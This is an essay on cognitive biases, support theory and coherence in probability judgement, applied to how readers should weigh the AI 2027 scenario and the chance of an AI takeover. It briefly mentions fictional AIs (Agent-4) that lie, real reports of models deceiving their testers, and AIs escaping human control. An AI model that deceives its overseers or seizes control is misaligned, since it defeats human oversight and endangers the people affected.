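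The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins discusses in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Asking for percentages isn't always enough. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 65% of 147 students still gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. But readers of AI 2027 can apply Gigerenzer's idea by imagining 100 futures that all begin in April 2025. They can count the futures in which China steals a leading American model by early 2027, then count how many of those also contain an AI takeover by 2030, which can't be a larger number.

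### Describing an event in more detail

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a broader explanation in 1994, called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability is:

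support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)

Replacing a general description with a list of particular cases usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked. Psychologists call this unpacking. For example, a reader might consider whether AI systems will take control of a major government by 2035. The general description could be unpacked into a takeover through persuasion, through hacking or through an army of robots. The alternative could be unpacked into slow research, strict regulation, a war that destroys chip factories, or AI that stays under control. With invented amounts of support, the reader's judgement changes as follows:

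| What the reader sees in detail | Support for a takeover | Support for no takeover | Judged probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Ways a takeover could happen | 3.5 | 8 | 30% |
| Ways it could fail to happen | 2 | 12 | 14% |
| Both | 3.5 | 12 | 23% |

The event is the same in all four rows, so a consistent judge would give it the same probability each time. Unpacking an event into a full list of cases should not change how likely it seems, whereas adding steps to a story should make it seem less likely, because the longer story describes a narrower event.

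AI 2027 describes in detail one ending in which humans lose control and another in which some humans keep it, so the endings partly balance each other on that question. But both follow from the same rapid progress up to October 2027, and readers see no equally detailed future in which AI research stalls. Support theory therefore predicts that the scenario will raise readers' probability estimates for early superintelligence more than for misalignment.

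### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The Istanbul experiment couldn't show whether a scenario inflates estimates or corrects ones that were too low. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found a way to detect inflation, which he reports in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. He tested scenario exercises on political experts, who gave probabilities for a full set of possible outcomes. These should add up to 100%, and before the exercises they roughly did, according to the economics website Econlib (2006). Tetlock then had the experts imagine many different scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

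Afterwards, the experts thought every outcome was more likely. The average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Support theory can explain how this happens. Suppose there are four outcomes, each with a support of 2. When an expert thinks about one of them, he lumps the other three together as "anything else" and gives them a combined support of 4 instead of 6. If he does this for each outcome, each gets a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or about 33%, and the total is about 133%.

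The exercises also made the experts' forecasts less accurate by raising their probabilities for events that did not happen. This finding depends partly on the outcome, since the same increase would have made the forecasts more accurate if Canada had broken up. The total of 158% is an error whatever happened. Dividing each estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it would not remove the bias if the estimates for the most vivid outcomes had risen the most.

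Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, and foxes, who are more open-minded and usually forecast better. In these exercises, the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst. The hedgehogs avoided the mistake because they dismissed strange possibilities. Even so, CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises Tetlock's book as finding that the benefits of closed-mindedness don't make up for the accuracy it loses.

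The results apply to people who write scenarios as well as to those who read them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are specialists who worked through many possible futures, and they report that writing AI 2027 changed their minds. Tetlock's findings are a reason to ask whether those changes were improvements. But the writers did not simply adopt the story's dates, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI were both later.

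Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose keeping scenarios but combining them with judgements of how likely each one is. For AI 2027, that would mean listing other futures alongside its two endings, including ones where AI progress is slow, and giving them all probabilities that add up to 100%.

### Marcus's criticism of AI 2027

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could cause human extinction, applied these findings to predictions about technology long before AI 2027. In his essay "Burdensome Details", he argues that each detail in a prediction needs its own evidence. A reader who accepts that China will try to steal an American model still needs separate reasons to believe that it will succeed, that the model will be the best available, and that the theft will happen in early 2027.

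In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar case against the scenario itself. He calls it masterful at making one nightmare vivid, but "dead on arrival" as an analysis of which futures are most likely. He compares its effect on readers to that of the Linda problem. He objects that the scenario's authors don't seriously analyse other scenarios or estimate how likely those are, and that they give no probabilities for the steps in their own.

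With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, Marcus also identifies some techniques that make the story convincing. For example, it switches from technology to politics at points where readers might ask how a new AI works. Readers learn about Agent-3 partly through a briefing to the President, whose officials agree that AGI is probably imminent. Their belief makes Agent-3 seem more real without adding evidence that anyone could build it, much as in the experiments.

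Marcus calls the scenario "a house of improbable longshots". He supposes that it depends on eight developments and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. He treats them as independent for simplicity and multiplies the chances to get 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that the chance of human-like pets replacing us within a decade, as in the race ending, is "indistinguishable from zero".

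Marcus's point about the missing probabilities is stronger than his calculation. The authors did publish probability distributions for some milestones, such as the superhuman coder, in an appendix that he praises. But a reader can't tell from a scene in the story how likely the authors think it is, because they can describe an event they consider improbable as vividly as one they consider likely.

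### Multiplying too many steps

Marcus's result depends heavily on the assumption that the eight developments are independent. Suppose the first, AI that greatly speeds up AI research, has a 5% chance of arriving on schedule. If it does, then much of what sceptics believe about the field was wrong, and they should reconsider their estimates for the other seven. The chance of each, given all the earlier ones, might be 30%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%. Multiplying all eight numbers gives about 0.18%, which is still very low but more than 40 million times Marcus's figure.

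Yudkowsky describes a multiple-stage fallacy, in which a critic breaks an outcome into many stages, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. That number can be too low because the critic doesn't assume the earlier stages have happened when estimating each later one, or because the critic is reluctant to assign high probabilities. For example, if a critic splits each of ten 90% stages in two and gives each of the 20 parts 90%, the product falls from 35% to 12%. Each part should have had about 95%, which would have kept the product at 35%.

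Support theory suggests why such lists are convincing. A list of 20 things that must go right also spells out 20 ways to fail, and people tend to judge an outcome more likely when the ways it could happen are spelled out. The sceptic's list can therefore mislead in the same way as the forecaster's story, but in the opposite direction.

Another problem is that multiplying the chances of each longshot arriving on time gives the probability of the schedule rather than the outcome. Marcus writes that if any of the longshots is late, the whole timeline moves back, so the later events may still happen a few years afterwards. He does think that some of them, such as AI going completely beyond human control, might never happen. The outcome depends on those events, so his probabilities for them without dates would be more useful.

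### Comparing stories with the same amount of detail

Any detailed account of the future has a tiny probability, including the one that turns out to be true. If someone tosses a coin 20 times, the exact sequence they get had a probability of less than one in a million, even though some sequence had to occur. A low joint probability doesn't distinguish a bad scenario from a good one. Marcus's calculation could also give a very low probability to a detailed story in which AI progress stalls in 2026, a famous laboratory goes bankrupt and Congress loses interest.

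Comparing the probabilities of stories is useful when they have about the same amount of detail. If AI 2027's path had a probability of 0.1% and an equally detailed story of slow progress had 0.02%, AI 2027 would be the better guess, even though both would almost certainly be wrong. But this wouldn't mean that AI will probably advance quickly, because there may be many more slow stories than fast ones. If there were ten fast stories at 0.1% each and 4,000 slow ones at 0.02% each, their total probabilities would be 1% and 80%.

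Many of the details may also be replaceable. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Scott Alexander as hoping that the scenario would be concrete enough for people to disagree and "write their own thing". Lunt did so, calling the scenario's predictions "way off" and publishing a different set. If the authors would accept a substitute for a detail, its improbability is little evidence against their main claims. Lifland sees the bioweapon as a detail of this kind.

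A detail can persuade readers even if the scenario's writers would willingly replace it with another. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills gaps in a case with guesses about the motive or the method. Each guess can only lower the probability of the lawyer's account, but it can make the case more convincing to the jury. The lawyer may be willing to swap one guess for another, but that doesn't make the jury any less biased. Scenario writers would protect readers better by marking which details they would exchange and listing the alternatives.

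### Why the story is too smooth

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms largely agrees with the forecast and puts the most likely date for losing control of the Earth in 2028. He still calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth", because the next 30 months were bound to contain wild surprises. His examples include extreme tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a chief executive exposed as a criminal, and drastic regulation. He writes that adding a few such events would give the story a more realistic level of strangeness, but would also make it less realistic because those particular events are unlikely.

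Lifland also accepts that a story made only of likely events has fewer surprises than the future usually does, but adding a surprise makes the story less likely. Suppose each of Harms's five surprises independently has a 25% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.75⁵, or 24%. The chance that a war over Taiwan happens and the other four don't is 0.25 × 0.75⁴, or 8%. The story with no surprises is therefore three times as likely as the one with only the war. An author who wants the most likely story should leave out all five surprises, even though there is a 76% chance that at least one will happen and make the story wrong.

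Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. No single cause of failure looks likely enough to include in the scenario, so readers may underestimate how likely failure is overall.

Leaving surprises out of a scenario mainly affects its dates. Harms points out that surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. He puts the median story at around 2030 or 2031, although the most likely single story has humans losing control at the end of 2027. He also predicted that people would later judge the scenario too fast because some unlikely event had happened. The authors can state their median dates next to the story, as they did, but readers have to remember to use them. Adding one particular surprise to the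 story would not fix the problem.

### Separating the argument from the story

Neither Tversky and Kahneman nor Tetlock tested stories about AI, but their findings suggest how readers of AI 2027 could check themselves. Suppose a reader puts the probability of an AI takeover by 2030 at 5% before reading it and 20% afterwards. Some of the increase may be justified, for example if the reader learned that AI which automates AI research could speed up its own development. The rest may come from the vivid scenes and the characters' motives. The experiments can't show how much each contributed.

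To find out, the reader could list the claims that changed their mind, without the characters and scenes, and ask whether those claims alone support 20%. They could also write an equally detailed story in which AI systems never take over. If their estimate then falls to 8%, it probably depended on whichever story they had considered last.

Even if the whole increase were an illusion, the reader would only return to 5%. They would have no reason to go lower, because a true forecast can also persuade people through its vivid details.

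## What passing or failing the test does to the probabilities

Even after setting aside a scenario's vividness, a reader can treat the result of a consistency test as evidence. How much the result should change their estimate of the scenario's probability depends on how often a wrong scenario would get the same result.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a reader gives a scenario a 5% chance of being right in outline, meaning that its main developments happen in roughly the order and at roughly the dates it gives. If it is right, it has a 95% chance of passing. It could still fail because a story that is right in outline can contain a wrong figure or a misplaced scene. If it is wrong, it has an 80% chance of passing, because authors revise until they find no more contradictions. The following table applies these invented numbers to 10,000 scenarios.

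| Result | Right in outline | Wrong | Total | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 475 | 7,600 | 8,075 | 5.9% |
| Fail | 25 | 1,900 | 1,925 | 1.3% |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |

A pass therefore raises the probability from 5% to about 5.9%, and a failure cuts it to about 1.3%. These figures come from Bayes' rule, which divides the number of right scenarios with a given result by the number of all scenarios with that result. A pass has little effect because the reader expected one anyway. If the authors revised so thoroughly that every scenario passed, right or wrong, a pass would leave the probability at 5%.

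Passing a test raises a story's probability more when wrong stories are less likely to pass. Outsiders can make the test harder by choosing their questions after publication, when the authors can no longer revise the text to fit them. The table compares three tests, again using invented numbers and a starting probability of 5%.

| Test | Right stories that pass | Wrong stories that pass | After a pass | After a failure |
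|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' own check before publication | 95% | 80% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Outsiders' check after publication | 90% | 30% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| A very strict outsiders' check | 60% | 10% | 24.0% | 2.3% |

Passing the strictest test raises a scenario's probability of being right the most, but failing it lowers that probability less than in the other two rows, because many scenarios that are right also fail. A test that rejected every surprising development would have this weakness.

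Calculating DeepCent's lag from the date of the theft and the computing shares resembles the outsiders' check, if AI 2027 was written without that calculation. But a test can only distinguish between stories that would get different results, and the lag would fit just as well in a version of AI 2027 with every date four years later. A reader who thought the later version three times as likely as the original before the calculation should still think so afterwards. Philosophers call this the alternative systems objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, it holds that for any coherent set of beliefs there could be others that are just as coherent and contradict it.

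### When a better fit makes a story less likely

Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether beliefs that fit together better are more likely to be true. In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a detective story to argue that they often aren't. A detective believes that Mr Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several credible witnesses claim to have seen him commit it. But another credible witness claims to have seen him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she has one more belief that could be false, so the probability that all of them are true has fallen.

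Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He argues that people want true beliefs, which is different from wanting no false ones, since someone who only wanted to avoid error could believe almost nothing. The belief about the twin makes Dunnit's guilt more likely and none of the detective's other beliefs less likely.

His reply suits readers of a scenario, who usually care more about the outcome than about whether every sentence comes true. A merger of American companies could repair AI 2027's race ending, and it might well make an AI takeover more likely if it really happened. But unlike the detective, who has evidence of a twin, an author who adds a merger to the story has no new evidence that one will happen.

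Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson pointed out in 2002 that people who have reports of several claims should ask how likely the claims are given those reports. A larger and more coherent set of claims can then be more probable than a smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the dispute with an example about an animal called Tweety. The version below adds invented numbers.

Tweety is chosen at random from 400 animals in a zoo. Four are penguins and one is an ostrich. The other 395 are either birds that can fly or other animals that can't. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety can't fly. Each is five times as likely to make their report if it is true as if it is false.

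The five flightless birds match both reports. Each of the other 395 animals conflicts with one report, so it counts a fifth as much, and together they count as 79. The probability that both reports are true is 5 ÷ (5 + 79), or 6.0%.

Rick, who is as reliable as the others and hasn't spoken to them, then reports that Tweety is a penguin. The four penguins match all three reports and count as 1 each. The ostrich conflicts with one report and counts as 0.2. The other 395 animals conflict with two reports and count as 0.04 each, or 15.8 in total. The probability that all three reports are true is 4 ÷ (4 + 0.2 + 15.8), or 20%. Adding Rick's report has made the set both more coherent and more probable.

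But suppose Rick has never seen Tweety and says "penguin" only because it reconciles what Jane and Carl said. He would have said it whatever Tweety was, so his report is no evidence. The three claims fit together exactly as well as before, but the probability that all three are true is now 4 ÷ 84, or 4.8%, which is lower than the 6.0% for two claims. Scenario writers who add a step to reconcile two others are in the same position as Rick, unless they have separate evidence for the step.

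### What the impossibility theorems prove

The zoo example shows that greater coherence can go with a higher probability when the witnesses are independent. Two theorems prove that this doesn't always happen.

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider several sources that each report one claim. The sources are independent, which means that each report depends only on whether its own claim is true and not on the other claims or reports. They are also partly reliable, so each is more likely to make its report if the claim is true but can be wrong. All of them have the same reliability r, which is 1 minus the chance of a report when the claim is false divided by the chance when it is true. A useless source has an r of 0 and a perfect one has an r of 1. If a₀ is the probability before the reports that none of the claims is false,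 a₁ that exactly one is, and so on, then for three claims:

probability that all are true = a₀ ÷ (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + a₃(1 − r)³)

The calculation for Tweety used this formula with r at 0.8. Bovens and Hartmann apply it to two sets of three claims.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true if r = 0.9 | All true if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% | 17% |
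| Second set | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

With reliable sources, the main danger is that a single report is wrong, which is less likely in the second set. With less reliable sources, two wrong reports are also a serious possibility, which makes the second set riskier. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims relate to one another, so it must rank the two sets the same way whatever the reliability. The ranking is misleading when r is 0.9 if it puts the first set higher, and when r is 0.5 if it puts the second set higher.

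Both sets have a 5% chance of being entirely true before anyone reports anything, so the result doesn't depend on one being less likely than the other. It does assume that a measure can rank any two sets by coherence. Bovens and Hartmann think we should give up this assumption, and some sets may be impossible to rank against each other.

Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could also avoid the conflict by giving the two sets the same score. His own theorem uses a simpler case, in which two independent witnesses say the same thing. Each witness either always tells the truth or just guesses, and nobody knows which. If h is the probability of the claim beforehand and k is the chance that a given witness is reliable, the probability after both reports is:

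(h + k(1 − h))² ÷ (h + k²(1 − h))

If there are ten equally likely suspects and both witnesses name Steve, h is 10%. If both instead say that the culprit is Steve, Martin or David, h is 30%. When each witness has only a 10% chance of being reliable, the formula gives 33% for Steve and 45% for the group. When that chance is 50%, it gives 93% for Steve and 89% for the group. The vaguer claim is therefore more likely to be true when the witnesses are probably guessing, but the specific one is more likely when they may well know who did it. Their agreement on a single name is then hard to explain as luck, which makes it strong evidence that they do know.

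No measure that gives the two cases different degrees of coherence can match both results. Olsson proves that the same problem arises for every measure of coherence based on the probabilities of the claims, unless the measure gives all cases of this kind the same score. His conditions favour coherence, because the witnesses are independent, each report alone makes the claim more likely, and he compares only cases with equally reliable witnesses.

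### Why the steps of a scenario are not independent witnesses

A scenario doesn't meet the theorems' favourable conditions because its steps aren't independent reports. If they were, what AI 2027 says about China's theft of Agent-2 would depend only on whether the theft will happen. But the authors wrote each period to follow from the one before, and the August lag fits the February theft at least partly because the same people wrote both.

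Olsson writes that coherence doesn't affect the likelihood of truth if the witnesses "have fudged their story into agreement". Scenario authors also make the parts of their stories agree, openly and for good reasons, but the resulting coherence still doesn't make the story more likely to be true. Olsson's earlier article, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002), gives the example of a well-composed novel, which is usually untrue even though it may be more coherent than reality.

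Another theorem, by the philosopher Michael Huemer, shows that if two reports are independent given the facts and neither alone changes the probability of a claim, their agreement doesn't change it either (Poston 2021, *Coherence & Confirmation*). A reader who puts no trust in the authors' judgement therefore has no more reason to believe a scenario because its 50 steps fit together. A reader who does trust their judgement can count it as evidence, but shouldn't count it again for every step.

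Agreement between separate teams is better evidence than a match between a story's dates and its authors' own forecast. For example, FutureSearch's forecasters also expected the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher to take months. This supports months over years, but less strongly than two fully independent reports would, because both teams may rely on the same research and make the same mistakes.

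### The reply from defenders of coherence

Defenders of coherence can accept the theorems and still say that more coherent sets of claims tend to be more probable, even if this isn't guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, most of the more coherent sets were also more probable. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, argue that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when people lack more direct evidence. Readers of a scenario are in this position until its events are due.

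Hartmann and Trpin give the example of three studies, which find that glaciers are melting, sea levels are rising, and the sea surface is getting warmer. These findings are more plausible together than if the second study had found falling sea levels and the third no change in temperature. The example is convincing because researchers measured three different things. If one person had invented all three studies, their fit would show only that the inventor understood the subject. Hartmann and Trpin also assume that the sources are independent and partly reliable, so their argument supports trusting coherent evidence much more than it supports trusting a coherent scenario.

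Scenario writers have a better defence in a story from Poston. One night he saw a strange shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom and dismissed it. The next day the boy said something like "snake", which Poston took for play. A few days later his six-year-old daughter, while playing with her brother, also said there was a snake. Each event seemed irrelevant to Poston until he noticed how the three fitted together. He then searched the room and found a real snake.

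A scenario can help readers in the same way. Someone may have ignored separate news reports about AI that writes code, theft of trade secrets and models that deceive their testers. After reading AI 2027, they may see that these could all be part of the same danger. They can then reasonably raise their estimate of how likely that danger is, because the reports come from different sources and the scenario's authors didn't make them up. The theft of Agent-2 and the lies of Agent-4 are fictional, so they add no evidence.

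A pass can also be evidence about the authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in simple cases, greater coherence makes it more likely that the witnesses are reliable, although no measure of coherence makes this true in every case. A team that gets its arithmetic right may also have thought carefully about its premises. This is a reason to expect right stories to pass more often than wrong ones, as in the example with 95% and 80%.

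### From a faulty path to the outcome

If a scenario strictly contradicts itself, the exact path it describes has a probability of zero. The outcome can still come about in other ways, so its probability falls only by as much as it depended on the contradictory part.

Suppose a reader gives AI takeover a 30% chance, including 1 percentage point for the exact path described in a scenario, and then finds a contradiction in that path. A contradictory path can't happen, so the reader has to reassign that point to other futures. The simplest assumption is that the mistake has no bearing on those futures, so they keep their relative weights. Takeover then has 29 of the remaining 99 points, or about 29.3%.

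Even this small fall may be too large. If the contradiction is just a wrong number of chips in a footnote, the reader probably meant to give the point to the story with any reasonable number of chips. The point then belongs to the corrected path, which has the same ending, so the probability of takeover stays at 30%.

The result is very different if other paths share the faulty step. Suppose that paths carrying 20 of takeover's 30 percentage points need a step that turns out to be impossible. Removing those 20 points leaves takeover with 10 of the remaining 80, or 12.5%. This assumes that no other step could replace the impossible one, that the step occurs only in futures that end in takeover, and that the remaining futures keep their relative weights.

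The last two assumptions can easily be wrong. If the impossible step also occurs in 15 points' worth of futures without a takeover, those are ruled out too, and takeover has 10 of the remaining 65 points, or 15.4%. If the reader instead thinks that history would follow the 20 points' worth of paths up to the impossible step and then avoid a takeover, all 20 points move to futures without one, and takeover has a 10% chance.

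A contradiction between two steps rarely rules out a step that many paths share. It shows only that the two can't both happen, and other paths may include one without the other. If a story has a treaty that bans large data centres and a company that openly builds one without breaking the treaty, that story is impossible, but another could include either the treaty or the data centre. To rule out a shared step, a critic has to show that it contradicts itself or conflicts with something in every path that includes it.

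### A procedure, and how it applies to AI 2027

A reader can use these calculations to judge an objection to a scenario:

1. Find the faulty step. List the fewest claims that can't all be true, or that need a missing reason, and decide which one has to change.
2. Make the smallest repair, then check that it fits the rest of the story and that the ending still follows. If it does, give the path's probability to the repaired version, or less if the repair needs an unlikely event.
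3. Ask how many other paths to the outcome need the same step. Estimate their share of the outcome's probability, along with the share of other futures that contain the step, and recalculate.

Buterin's objection that people in the race ending should have strong defences by 2030 is a good test of the procedure. The faulty step in AI 2027 is the assumption that a single coalition of AIs controls all the most advanced technology, since the scenario doesn't explain what happened to the other American companies.

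The smallest repair is to add a sentence about the merger in 2028, which leaves the ending intact. The more likely the reader thinks such a merger is, the more probability the path keeps. But the whole path accounts for only about one percentage point, so the probability of the outcome stays close to 30% whatever the reader thinks of the merger.

The objection could matter at the third step of the procedure. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 35% chance that one coalition will control all the strongest AI. Of those 35 percentage points, 20 end in takeover and 15 don't, perhaps because the coalition's AI is aligned. The other 10 points for takeover come from futures in which several companies survive but all their AIs are misaligned, a possibility Abram Demski raised in the discussion of Buterin's argument. The chance of takeover is then 20 ÷ 35, or 57%, if a coalition forms, and 10 ÷ 65,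 or 15.4%, if it doesn't.

Buterin gives reasons to doubt that one side will get so far ahead, but he doesn't show that it is impossible. If he persuades the reader to halve the chance of a coalition to 17.5%, the chance of takeover becomes 0.175 × 57% + 0.825 × 15.4%, or about 22.7%. If the reader concludes that no coalition can form, the chance of takeover falls to 15.4%. Looking for a missing reason helped find the step, but the reader needs evidence about companies and governments to decide whether the chance of a coalition is 35%, 17.5% or zero.

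The result also depends on how the reader divides the 30 points for takeover. A reader who shares Demski's doubt that even hundreds of companies would be enough might give only 12 of them to futures with a coalition and 18 to futures without one. Ruling out a coalition would then remove 27 points, the 12 plus the 15 for futures with a coalition but no takeover. Takeover would keep 18 of the remaining 73 points, or 24.7%. So even if Buterin were entirely right about the coalition, this reader's chance of takeover would fall by only about five points.

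## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

The readers in these calculations obey the rules of probability, but coherent probabilities can still be far from the truth. But a theorem shows that anyone with incoherent probabilities can improve them without new evidence. Researchers have also tested whether people and AI models with more coherent probabilities make better forecasts.

### What the theorem guarantees

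Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an American AI company will report the theft of a model this year and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that none will. The two answers add up to 120%, so they are incoherent.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a company reports a theft, the forecaster's score is (0.4² + 0.6²) ÷ 2, or 0.26. If no company does, the two errors swap places and the score is still 0.26. Changing both answers to 50% would have given 0.25 in either case.

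The mathematician Bruno de Finetti began the study of this guarantee using squared errors. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended it to all continuous "proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters expect the best score when they state what they really believe. The paper proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better in every outcome, and that no set beats a coherent one in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) showed that the continuity condition can be weakened.

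Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. With absolute error, the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, so the forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating.

A graph shows why the theorem is true. Its axes are the probability of a theft and the probability of no theft. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every coherent forecast is on the line between them. Moving a forecast from (0.6, 0.6) to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both outcomes.

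Some corrections make the answers coherent but can worsen the score. Suppose the answers are 90% that the theft happens and 30% that it doesn't. Dividing both by 1.2 gives a coherent 75% and 25%, but worsens the score from 0.05 to 0.0625 if the theft happens. Subtracting 10 percentage points from each gives 80% and 20%, which scores better than the original answers whether or not the theft happens.

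The theorem also doesn't say that every coherent forecast beats every incoherent one.

| Theft, no theft | Coherent? | Score if a theft is reported | Score if none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | No | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 50%, 50% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99%, 1% | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 90%, 20% | No | 0.025 | 0.725 |

A coherent forecast is certain to beat 60% for a theft and 60% for no theft only if it puts the chance of a theft between about 49% and 51%. If there is no theft, a coherent forecast of 99% and 1% scores almost four times worse than 60% and 60%. If there is a theft, an incoherent forecast of 90% and 20% scores ten times better than a coherent 50% and 50%. The guaranteed gain from coherence in this example is 0.01, much less than a forecaster could gain by knowing something about thefts.

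The guarantee covers the combined error of the two answers, not the error of each one. If a theft happens, changing both answers from 60% to 50% raises the squared error of the answer about theft from 0.16 to 0.25, but lowers that of the answer about no theft by more, from 0.36 to 0.25.

### Studies of people

Coherent people are not necessarily better forecasters, because people can be coherent for reasons unrelated to what they know. Wright, Rowe and colleagues (1994) concluded in *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting* that differences in coherence between people might not predict differences in accuracy.

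Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that this conclusion was premature because the early experiments had too few participants to detect a correlation reliably. In those experiments, opposite errors also cancelled out in the measure of coherence but not in the measure of accuracy, so a person whose probabilities added up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next could seem perfectly coherent.

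In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues combined many people's probabilities and gave more weight to the coherent ones. They asked 58 psychology students for the probabilities of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For the first moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Thirty students worked through all the other topics before returning to the same one, and the other 28 judged all four statements on a topic in a row.

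Collins and colleagues reanalysed the answers. They first corrected everyone's probabilities to make them coherent, so that any further gain would come from weighting by coherence. In the best case, this weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with a simple average. The weighting worked better with the students who had answered related questions far apart.

When the earlier answers are 60 questions back, it's harder for someone who is guessing to stay coherent, but not for someone who knows the answer. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will say 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for either. Someone who is guessing might say 70%, 40% and 90%, which is incoherent because the first two add up to 110%. If the questions come together, the guesser can notice this and lower the first two answers until they add up to 90%, without learning anything about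 the moon landing.

Checking for coherence can't identify someone who is certain that Aldrin was first, since 0%, 100% and 100% are coherent too. It can also reward people who commit to nothing. Collins and colleagues analysed another set of experiments, in which 2,858 participants used statistics to work out probabilities about two species of turtle. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 38%, but some large groups did slightly worse than medium-sized ones. Four participants had answered 50% to everything, which happened to be coherent, and large groups were more likely to include one of them.

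The turtle experiments gave people all the information they needed, so anyone who applied the rules of probability correctly got the right answer, whereas the moon question also required knowledge. This difference affected whether coherence on some questions predicted accuracy on others, which it did fairly well in the turtle experiments. In the general-knowledge test, weighting people by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped only slightly when related questions were far apart and hardly at all when they were asked together. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes a similar pattern in an experiment that included forecasts, where weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

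Unlike those experiments, *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) started with people who had already proved to be good forecasters. It compared the test results of "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants each year in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, with those of ordinary participants and undergraduates.

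One of their two surveys, taken by 67 superforecasters, 90 ordinary forecasters and 186 undergraduates, included five problems that require Bayes' rule. In one, they had to estimate the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive scan. The correct answer, given the figures provided, was about 7.8%, and 40% of superforecasters came within a percentage point of it, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. Over all five problems, superforecasters averaged about 51% correct, ordinary forecasters 25% and undergraduates 19%. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong were usually about as far off as others who got it wrong.

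Mellers and colleagues also combined the tests into one score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. These figures overstate what coherence alone can predict, because the score also included how precisely people interpreted words like "likely" and how well they distinguished extreme phrases. The superforecasters were well educated and had worked in teams, which may have helped them in both the tests and the tournaments. The tests also did not measure whether the superforecasters' tournament forecasts were coherent with one another.

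Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, avoided some of these problems by using poker. They asked 45 novices, 37 amateurs and 186 experts how many of 1,000 three-card deals would contain cards from one suit, two suits or three. The correct answers are about 50, 550 and 400. Every deal falls into exactly one of these groups, so a coherent person's three estimates add up to 1,000. Participants also answered similar questions about coloured balls.

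Accurate answers are automatically coherent, so measuring both on the same answers can produce a misleading correlation. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another. They calculated 30 such correlations for each of three groups: experts, novices and amateurs. The correlation was significantly positive in 27 cases for the experts, 25 for the novices and 16 for the amateurs, and it was never significantly negative. The experts were also more coherent and more accurate than the other two groups.

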